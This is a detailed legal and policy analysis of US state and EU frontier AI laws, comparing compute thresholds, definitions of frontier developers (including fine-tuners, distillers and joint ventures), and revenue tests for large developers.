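Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, an undated commentary written after Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, says that no current foundation model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had already identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. The two claims conflict, and Epoch's is much better supported. Its estimate of Grok-3's training compute would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

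The claim about orders of magnitude is wrong even without Grok-3. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and Llama 3.1 405B is within a factor of three of the threshold. The commentary also seems inconsistent, because it estimates that five to eight companies already fall under the law, and none would if no training run had come near the threshold.

Epoch's figures are estimates, and their quality varies a lot. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision, and for eight of the models it gives no figure, only a judgment that they probably exceed 10^25 operations. When Epoch lacks details of a model's training, it often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9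 × 10^24, so a regulator who relied on test scores would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold of 10^25.

A model's place on the list can depend on judgment, as Inflection-2.5's does. Its developer reported using 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed an earlier model from the same company that had used 1.0 × 10^25, so Epoch assumed that it had used at least as much and recorded 1.0 × 10^25.

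### Why outsiders can rarely check

Anyone can calculate a model's training compute if its developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, as some developers of open-weight models do. Most leading companies publish neither of these numbers, nor how many chips they used and for how long. Epoch's data include 70 notable base models from 2023, but known compute values for only 44. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry.

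The new laws do little to help the public find out how much compute was used to train a model. California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not state the training compute. New York requires much the same information, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If a company publishes no report for a model, an outsider cannot tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company is breaking the law.

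European regulators can find out more, because a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. The provider must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the large pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. Regulators can also ask companies for documents and interview their employees, according to the Financial Express article *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. None of these rules requires the provider to publish the figure.

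### How objective the test is in practice

For most developers, the estimate is far from the threshold. A university that trains a model with 10^22 operations uses one ten-thousandth of the American threshold, and no accounting method would bring it over. Grok-3 was clearly above the threshold, if Epoch's estimate is roughly right. CCIA's description of the frontier terms as "imprecise" doesn't fit either case.

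The choice of what to count matters more near the threshold. In the worked example, the narrowest count, which leaves out the answers generated during reinforcement learning, gives 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. If the same developer had also generated the synthetic data described above and repeated its pre-training calculations to save memory, counting everything would give about 1.7 × 10^26. A competent engineer could produce either number from the same facts.

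The Commission deals with part of this problem by accepting estimates that are, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30%, and it expects the provider to document its assumptions. The margin is realistic, but it means that if a provider reports anything between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of 10^25. The American statutes have no margin and no prescribed method, so a developer that treats itself as not covered because its best estimate is 9.5 × 10^25 may be in breach if that estimate is slightly too low.

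A careful company can avoid most of this risk by planning its training to stay well below the threshold, or by assuming that it is covered whenever a broad count would put it over. Both approaches rely on information the company already has. That is an advantage over a test such as "generality of output", where the company would have to guess what a court might think.

Enforcement is harder, because the developer has the logs and chooses how to count the compute. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. AGORA's copy of the law requires the state's Department of Technology, in its yearly recommendations on the frontier definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how complex the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. The compute threshold gives developers good advance notice, but outsiders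 will have trouble verifying who has crossed it for as long as developers can keep their figures private.

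## Who counts as a frontier developer

If one company plans, pays for and carries out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, it is the frontier developer. The definitions are harder to apply when the run has not started, when a company modifies a model that someone else trained, or when several organisations share the work.

### When a developer's status begins

The state definitions are similar but use different verbs. California's wording comes from AGORA's copy of Senate Bill 53. New York's comes from the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the RAISE Act amendment. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's wording comes from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect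 on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| State | Verbs | Whose compute, and when |
|---|---|---|
| California | "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | "the person has used, or intends to use" enough to meet the threshold |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois | "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model | "using computing power" that meets the threshold |
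| Connecticut | "intends to train, initiates the training of or trains" a foundation model | "uses, or intends to use" more than the threshold |

Suppose a company's board approves a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 March 2027. Training starts on 1 July and passes 10^26 operations around 10 August. In Connecticut the company becomes a frontier developer on 1 March, because it then intends to train the model. In California and New York it becomes one on 1 July, when it has started training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

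The date is less clear in Illinois. The law there defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of a developer doesn't include intended compute. On a literal reading, no frontier model exists until 10 August. A court would more likely choose 1 July, because otherwise the words "initiates the training of" would add almost nothing.

Connecticut's earlier date suits a whistleblower law because safety staff often assess a model's risks, and may need protection, while the company is still planning the model. In California the earlier months matter less, since a developer publishes its transparency report only when it deploys a model. From the start, though, a developer must still report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

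The verb tense also affects when a company stops being a frontier developer. In California and New York, a company that "has trained" a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another. Connecticut and Illinois use the present tense, so a company that has finished its last large training run and plans no more could argue that it no longer qualifies. Leading developers usually have another run in preparation, but a company that has stopped training frontier models may still be selling its last one.

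### How the state could prove intent

Connecticut's act doesn't specify how firm an intention has to be, but a training run of this size leaves plenty of evidence of intent. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Spending that much requires budgets, board approvals, and contracts for chips and electricity. The company's engineers will also have written down the planned model size and amount of training data, which are enough to calculate the planned compute.

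Weaker evidence of intention could be disputed. A founder who tells investors that the company will "one day" train the world's largest model has expressed an ambition, but a court would probably want some concrete step towards a particular run. An engineer's proposal that management never approved does not show that the company intended to carry it out. If management cancels an approved run before it starts, the company no longer has the required intention and stops being a frontier developer, unless it plans another run.

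A developer can also cross the threshold without intending to. If it plans a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations and later extends the run past 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer in Connecticut when it decides on the extension or, if it wasn't tracking the total, when the run passes 10^26.

Connecticut also requires that the person be "doing business in the state", a phrase that section 2 doesn't define. A company that trains its models in Texas but sells subscriptions to Connecticut residents would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether a laboratory with no customers in the state and one employee working there from home would qualify. New York's law instead applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

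### A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model

The hardest question under these definitions is whether a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is itself a frontier developer. Such start-ups are common. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a start-up downloads them and uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune the model to answer questions about tax law. At the prices above, the original training cost about $280 million and the fine-tuning about $14,000.

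In Connecticut, who counts as a frontier developer depends on the clause that defines which computing power counts toward the threshold. The total includes "any computing power used for original training" and for any fine-tuning or other material modifications that "such person applies to a preceding foundation model".

Under one reading, the two companies' compute counts together. The words "such person" limit only the modifications, and the clause doesn't require the same person to have done the original training, so the "preceding" model could be somebody else's. The total is then 2.0001 × 10^26 operations, which makes the start-up a frontier developer.

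The other reading counts only the operations the start-up itself used. The definition covers a person who trains a model "and, in doing so, uses, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, and the start-up used 10^22. On this reading, the clause still stops a developer from splitting its own training into stages and counting only one. It would also be odd to exclude strangers' modifications but include a stranger's original training run, which is usually far larger.

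The second reading is better, and California's wording makes this clearer. The tuned model may well be a frontier model in California, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as including "cumulative compute" from initial training and later modifications. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the start-up has not. New York's text is the same. Illinois leaves out the words "the person has used", which makes the first reading more plausible there, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the state's thresholds "materially identical" to those of California and New York.

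Legislative analyses mostly support the own-compute reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". A start-up with a $14,000 budget has no such access. The legislature's findings also list "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim.

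The analysis by Connecticut's Office of Legislative Research, printed with the committee's bill, is less helpful. It refers to compute used "for original training and for changes to a preceding foundation model", omitting the words "such person applies", so it fits either reading. Its one-line summary describes developers that train large-scale models "using a large quantity of computing power", which somewhat favours counting only the developer's own compute.

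California's earlier frontier bill, Senate Bill 1047, dealt with fine-tuning explicitly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis describes a separate test, under which a fine-tuned version of a covered model was itself covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, summarises a version with a spending test, which made the fine-tuner responsible if it spent $10 million or more and the original developer responsible otherwise. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Its successor has no separate test for fine-tuned models, but the legislature seems unlikely to have dropped a high threshold for fine-tuners in order to cover all of them.

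If the first reading prevailed, the start-up's duties in Connecticut would be light, mainly a notice to safety staff and a check of its employment policies. California would require a transparency report and incident reports. The bigger problem would be the definition's breadth, because anyone who fine-tuned such a model could qualify, including a doctoral student. Vahid Behzadan's request that Connecticut refine the definition to protect researchers and small startups therefore had a basis in the text, even though no university is likely to train a frontier model from scratch.

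No Connecticut agency has express power to settle the question by regulation. The committee's bill would have let the Commissioner of Consumer Protection adopt regulations for the frontier section, but the enacted version omits that power. California's legislature likewise removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

### Who answers for the modified model

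If the start-up is not a frontier developer, the original developer may worry that it is responsible for the start-up's version. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet raised this concern in a joint letter on Senate Bill 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. They asked the legislature to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, raised the same concern and proposed a one-sentence fix, but the enacted law contains no such sentence.

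The complaint is weak when applied to transparency reports. A frontier developer must publish one "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified frontier model, which most naturally means a model the developer itself deploys. The original developer doesn't deploy the start-up's version and may not know it exists.

Incident reporting is harder to settle, because a developer must report critical safety incidents that pertain to "one or more of its frontier models", and a lawyer could dispute whether a modified copy is still "its" model. New York's law partly addresses this in its section on violations, which preserves a large frontier developer's right to assert that another person may be responsible for the harm.

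On the own-compute reading, it's possible that nobody has to publish a report on the modified version. That matters little for a tax assistant, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and this takes very little compute.

### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission calls this threshold an indicative criterion for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

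A third of the original compute for the model in the example is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and the start-up used less than a six-thousandth of that. If a modifier neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The table applies each rule to three companies that modify the model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

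| Compute used by the modifier | US frontier developer, own compute only | US frontier developer, original compute added | EU provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | No | Yes | No |
| 7 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The own-compute reading is weakest in the middle row. Under it, a company could spend nearly $100 million modifying a frontier model, make it much more capable, and still not be a frontier developer in any of the four states. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered the modified model. The European rule does cover it, but treats some modifiers differently for no strong reason. For example, 10^25 operations of further training would make a company a provider if the original model took 2 × 10^25, but not if it took 2 × 10^26, even though the second company has the more powerful model.

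### New York's distillation clause

Distillation also avoids the compute threshold. It produces a new model and leaves the larger one unchanged, so the result is hard to describe as a modification of "a preceding foundation model". Even a reading of the definition that adds the larger model's compute would probably not cover a distilled model.

The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling capabilities into it from an existing frontier model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the ordinary compute threshold.

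A "large developer" had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, according to an alert on JD Supra. A start-up that spent $6 million on distillation would therefore have had a frontier model without being a large developer. The clause mainly meant that companies already spending heavily had duties for more of their models.

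The March 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act repealed the whole article and replaced it with definitions taken almost word for word from California. The new definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment replaced the compute-based test for large developers with a test of $500 million in annual revenue.

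This leaves a gap, although the clause would have been difficult to apply. A developer would have had to know whether the parent model was a frontier model, which outsiders can rarely tell. Much of the public web now contains text written by chatbots, so a court would also have had to decide when ordinary training on web data became distillation.

### Joint training, acquisitions and universities

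Suppose two companies share a training run and each contributes 6 × 10^25 operations. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the two companies together are a frontier developer, because the definition of a "person" includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert".

Connecticut's definition of a person includes associations and partnerships but has no phrase about acting in concert. If companies have formed a partnership, the act covers the partnership. If they have only signed a contract to share chips, they could argue that no single person used enough compute to be covered. California's frontier chapter does not define "person" among its own terms.

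The same argument could work within one corporate group. One subsidiary might do the pre-training with 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and another the reinforcement learning with 3.5 × 10^25. The laws combine affiliates' revenue to decide whether a frontier developer is large, but they have no matching rule for compute. A company could argue that the legislature knew how to combine affiliates and chose not to for compute. A court would probably look for a way around that argument, for example by finding that the parent company trained the model through its subsidiaries. This potential loophole is the best practical argument for adding the original compute to the modifier's, which would make the second subsidiary a frontier developer.

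The effect of an acquisition on frontier developer status depends on what the buyer acquires. If it buys the shares of a laboratory that has trained a frontier model, the laboratory remains a separate legal person and keeps its status, but the new parent's revenue counts towards the laboratory's size. If the two merge into one corporation, the merged corporation normally takes over the laboratory's obligations. A buyer that acquires only the model's weights does not become a frontier developer through the purchase, because it did not train the model. It becomes one only by training a model of its own or modifying the purchased one heavily enough.

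New York's act only partly addresses such sales. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement to the state whenever ownership of the model changes, but a buyer that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer. The penalty provision applies more broadly, to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. The act defines "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model."

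New York is also the only one of these states whose law clearly exempts universities. The exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also covers the Empire AI consortium, a research computing partnership. A university's spin-off company would not qualify. Neither Section 2 of Connecticut's act nor California's definitions exempt universities. The lack of an exemption makes little difference as long as only a developer's own compute counts, since few universities could spend $140 million on one training run.

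### Connecticut's undefined "frontier model"

The Connecticut General Assembly's committee bill used "frontier model", without defining the term, in its definition of a frontier developer. This did little harm because the same sentence set a threshold of 10^26 operations, so only someone who used that much compute could be covered.

The Senate corrected that definition by writing "foundation model", but it made the opposite change to the definition of catastrophic risk, which had referred to a "foundation model" throughout. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's final act, the risk must come from a "frontier model", and this time no number follows the term. The drafters may have copied the term from California's law, which defines it.

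The missing definition of "frontier model" now affects which employees the law protects. Suppose a frontier developer also makes a small biology assistant, trained with 10^24 operations, and a safety engineer reports that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The engineer has the special protection for covered employees if "frontier model" means any foundation model that a frontier developer makes. But if the term covers only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the assistant can't legally count as posing a catastrophic risk, and the engineer loses that protection.

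A court is very unlikely to strike down the section over one missing definition. Section 1-2z of the Connecticut General Statutes directs courts to interpret a statute by first considering its text and its relationship to other statutes. Courts may consider outside evidence, such as a bill's history, only if the text is ambiguous or produces absurd or unworkable results. The term "frontier model" is ambiguous enough for a court to consider such evidence.

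The court would probably interpret "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold appears in the same section's definition of a frontier developer, and California, New York and Illinois all define "frontier model" that way. The change from "foundation" to "frontier" also suggests that the Senate meant to narrow the definition.

The engineer's lawyer would, however, have a reasonable case. The exclusions from catastrophic risk and most of the definition of a covered employee still refer to a "foundation model", and a court may be reluctant to read a whistleblower law narrowly. The legislature could settle the matter by adding California's definition of a frontier model to section 2, or by restoring the committee's wording if it wants to protect employees who report dangers from smaller models.

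## The revenue test for large frontier developers

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and New York's, as given in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, use identical wording for this test. Connecticut's test works the same way, and according to Latham & Watkins, so does Illinois's.

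The test is based on revenue rather than profit, so a company that loses billions can still meet it. Revenue from every source counts, whether or not it is related to AI, and neither California nor New York limits the count to in-state sales.

An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Neither statute defines "control" or "gross revenues". The meaning of "gross revenues" matters when companies in a group trade with each other. Suppose a laboratory's only revenue is $300 million from selling access to its models to its parent, whose only revenue is $400 million from reselling that access. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $700 million, but consolidated accounts, which cancel out sales within a group, would show $400 million. The statutory phrase "collectively had" fits either method. Consolidation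 seems fairer, because only $400 million came into the group from outside.

### What changes above $500 million

| State | Every frontier developer | Extra duties of a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections | Published risk framework, reviewed yearly; summaries of risk assessments in transparency reports; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use; anonymous reporting process for staff |
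| New York | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | The same framework and summaries; a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years; a share of the regulator's costs |
| Connecticut | Whistleblower protections and notices | Anonymous reporting process for staff |

Exceeding the revenue threshold changes a developer's obligations least in Connecticut. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* refers to "more robust governance obligations" for large developers, but the only such obligation is the internal reporting process.

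In California and New York, the revenue test determines whether a developer must tell the public anything about a model's dangers. The basic transparency report does not have to cover risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its model weights.

The revenue line also affects who can be penalized. New York's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, misses an incident report or breaks its own framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes California's penalty of up to $1 million in the same terms. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law in both states, but these penalty clauses don't apply to it, so an attorney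 general would have to rely on some other power.

### How the figure arose

In early July 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Amendments at the 16 July hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement of more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. According to the committee's analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the aim was to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The analysis also cited the view of the governor's expert working group that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter. The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, which had used it in a transparency proposal published nine days before the hearing.

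The version of 5 September raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and added affiliates' revenue, which the July wording had left out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but doesn't explain the choice of $500 million. The higher threshold exempted more companies from the heavier duties. The same version also introduced two tiers, which gave developers below the threshold basic duties. Under the July wording, those developers would have had no duties, however much compute they used.

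The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet still objected that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They quoted the working group's warning that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss small companies with powerful models and bring in large companies from other industries that were only exploring AI. The danger of missing small companies is real, but the danger of bringing in companies only exploring AI is slight under the final text, since a company must first train a frontier model. It is also odd for CCIA to complain that the bill could miss companies, because it later argued in a letter in Connecticut that nearly the same definitions were too broad.

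Governor Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. He warned that a law covering only "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed a law that kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold for the main duties.

New York's test was originally based on a developer's spending. In the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, the law covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if its compute cost more than $100 million, according to the National Law Review, and a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. At the prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the two thresholds for a model nearly coincided. As computing became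 cheaper, a model could have met the compute threshold but fallen outside the law because it cost too little to train. With chips twice as fast at the same price, for example, the same run would have cost about $70 million.

Morrison Foerster says the switch to California's revenue test in March 2026 narrows the class of large developers and may make it easier for companies to comply in both states. For example, a laboratory that has spent $300 million on training and earned $20 million no longer counts as large.

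### The test applied to five kinds of company

OpenAI had revenue of roughly $3.7 billion in 2024, according to press reports, which is more than seven times the revenue threshold. For a company this far above the threshold, no dispute over affiliates or accounting methods could change the result.

Meta's annual report for 2024 gives revenue of about $164 billion, nearly all from advertising. If Meta trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, it is a large frontier developer even if the model earns nothing. That seems reasonable, although it is the outcome the working group warned about, because the heavier duties require money and staff, and a company with Meta's income can afford both.

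Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024. Because Alphabet controls the laboratory, all of that revenue counts toward the test, whichever subsidiary trains the model. If the test didn't count affiliates' revenue, a group could avoid it by training its models in a subsidiary with no customers.

A heavily funded laboratory with almost no revenue could train a frontier model and owe only the basic duties, because money from investors is not revenue in any ordinary sense. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. At the prices above, that would pay for about twenty training runs of 10^26 operations. Interest on a laboratory's cash might count as gross revenue, but at 4% a year the laboratory would need $12.5 billion in the bank to earn $500 million in interest.

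This is the test's worst failure, because a laboratory with $3 billion is well resourced by any normal standard. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), California's yearly review is supposed to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers".

The compute test excluded DeepSeek's V3 model regardless of the company's revenue. The Californian trade groups had named DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, as the kind of small but influential developer that a revenue threshold would miss. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the basis of the R1 model that made the company famous, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, 3% of the American threshold.

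If DeepSeek trains a frontier model, the revenue test would also count the income of the hedge fund High-Flyer, because both are under the common control of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. An American regulator would have trouble checking either company's accounts. A developer that releases its weights for free can also have millions of users without earning much from them.

### The delay of up to a year

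AI companies often announce an annualised run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The statutes use total revenue for the previous calendar year, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company.

Suppose a laboratory that has trained a frontier model earns $10 million in January 2026, and its monthly revenue then rises by $5 million every month. By December it earns $65 million a month, an annual run rate of $780 million. Its revenue for 2026 is only $450 million, so it is not a large frontier developer in 2027. If monthly revenue keeps rising by the same amount, its 2027 revenue passes $500 million in early July, but it becomes large only on 1 January 2028, sixteen months after August 2026, when its run rate first exceeded $500 million. It could release several models in that time without publishing a risk framework.

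By contrast, a company whose sales collapse keeps the heavier duties until the end of the year. Companies near the revenue threshold also face a practical problem, because their status can change on 1 January, before their accountants have closed the books for December. Auditors may take months longer. A company whose financial year ends in March or June must work out its calendar-year revenue from its quarterly accounts, because it has no audited figure for that period.

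It is unclear when an acquired laboratory becomes large. If a group with $2 billion of revenue buys a small laboratory in March 2027, the laboratory may become large at once, because its affiliates had that revenue in 2026, or only in 2028, because the group was not its affiliate in 2026. The first reading seems more natural, since the statutes refer to what the developer's affiliates earned the previous year, not to who its affiliates were then. Under the same reading, a group could free a laboratory from the heavier duties by spinning it off, even if the models and staff stayed the same.

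### Who counts as an affiliate

The definition of an affiliate closely follows Rule 405 under the federal Securities Act, so courts may also borrow that rule's definition of control. Rule 405 defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. Whether someone has control depends on the facts of each case, and the rule sets no percentage of shares that establishes it.

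The most common difficulty is deciding whether a minority investor controls a laboratory. Suppose a technology company with $50 billion of revenue owns 30% of a laboratory, appoints one of the laboratory's five directors and can veto a sale. The company can block some decisions but can't direct the laboratory's management, so it probably doesn't have control. If it could also appoint the chief executive, it might have control, and its $50 billion would then count toward the laboratory's revenue. A laboratory with more than $500 million of its own revenue meets the test whether or not an investor controls it.

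Cloud partners are usually easier to assess. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or licenses other developers' models is not a frontier developer. The company's revenue would count towards a laboratory's total only if one controlled the other or the same person controlled both. A contract that obliges a laboratory to train on one supplier's chips gives the supplier a lot of bargaining power, but normally not power over the laboratory's management.

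The test is harder to apply to an evenly split joint venture, where each parent can block the other and neither can direct the venture alone. If a court decides neither parent controls the venture, only the venture's own revenue counts, which may be close to zero. If it decides they control the venture jointly, both parents' revenue also counts.

Common control can also link unrelated businesses. If an investment fund owns most of an AI laboratory and most of a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' sales count towards the laboratory's revenue. An individual owner can link businesses in the same way, because New York's definition of a person includes individuals. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X before they merged in March 2025, so a test like this one would have counted X's revenue towards xAI's total even then.

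Outsiders often can't see these arrangements. New York requires privately held large developers to file a statement naming everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, but a developer that doesn't consider itself large won't file one. The statements therefore won't show regulators who owns the companies that dispute the label. New York's new office has broad rulemaking power, according to Morrison Foerster, and could try to define "control" by rule, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

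### The case for revenue

Despite these problems, revenue is much easier to check than training compute. Every company already calculates it for tax and investors, and listed companies publish audited accounts. A private laboratory can keep its figures secret, but an attorney general who obtains its accounts can check its revenue without an engineer. Once a company closes its December books, it also knows which duties apply for the rest of the new year, unless its ownership changes.

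Anthropic defended the test in its letter supporting Senate Bill 53, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Anthropic had an interest in the bill, since it said it already followed most of the practices the bill would require, but its argument has some merit. Writing a framework, reviewing it yearly and reporting regularly to the state take a small company about as much work as a large one.

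It is unclear how many small companies the revenue test exempts. A developer that has itself used more than 10^26 operations has probably spent over $100 million on a single model. California's July amendments deleted a proposed finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that finding was right, the revenue test mostly exempts well-funded developers that do not yet have much revenue.

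The revenue test would protect small firms if a court held that fine-tuning another company's frontier model makes a firm a frontier developer. The start-up that spent $14,000 on a tax assistant would then have to produce a basic transparency report in California, but not a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

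## Other ways to draw the line around large developers

The revenue test exempts a laboratory with $3 billion in funding but no customers, because it measures sales rather than the ability to build a dangerous model. Legislatures could use other measures. In their report for Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues sort the options into four groups: properties of the developer, the cost of building a model, properties of the model, and its impact on the public. The last two columns of the table are inferred from how each measure works.

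| Family | What it measures | Who has the figures | When the result is known | Ways around it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff, revenue, spending on AI | The company | Before training | Moving work or income to separate companies | Small companies with powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute, or the price of a training run | The developer, and sometimes its cloud provider | Before training, as an estimate | Favourable counting; distillation | Efficient or specialised models |
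| Model | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | The developer or an outside tester | After training | Weak testing | Dangers that nobody tests for |
| Impact | Number of users and what they use the model for | The developer, unless users download the model | After release | Selling through other companies | Models used only inside the company |

The duties a law can impose are limited by when a developer learns whether the law covers it. If the developer learns this only after release, a legislature can hardly require it to handle its training data in a certain way.

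It also matters whether outsiders can check who is covered. Bommasani and colleagues point to New York City's law on automated hiring tools, under which employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. In 2024, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted the required audit. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it did not apply to them.

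Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue, while one that wants to prevent misuse should test models for abilities that could be misused. California's law has both aims, which is partly why it uses two measures.

### Training compute, fixed or moving

The main advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it early. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but notes that developers often discover these only after training, or even after release. By then the model may have caused harm, or someone may have stolen it. With a compute threshold, a government can require a risk assessment before training begins. Belfield also expects the burden to fall on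 only five to ten companies, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost of development.

A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the training run that costs $140 million in the earlier examples will cost $35 million after four years. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI forecast about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

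Epoch's list of models, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. This count is too early to test either forecast, and later counts will also be unreliable because developers are secretive. The forecasts also count models rather than companies, and a company with ten models above the threshold is still one frontier developer.

A threshold can instead rise with the size of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold at one tenth of that run's compute, which in their median forecast would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If Grok-3 were the largest, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4.5 would be above it and Llama 3.1 405B slightly below.

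If a threshold depends on how much compute other developers have used, a developer can't calculate it without its rivals' figures, so a regulator would have to collect them and publish the threshold. One company's very large training run would also raise the threshold and free other developers from their duties, even though their models would be no safer than before.

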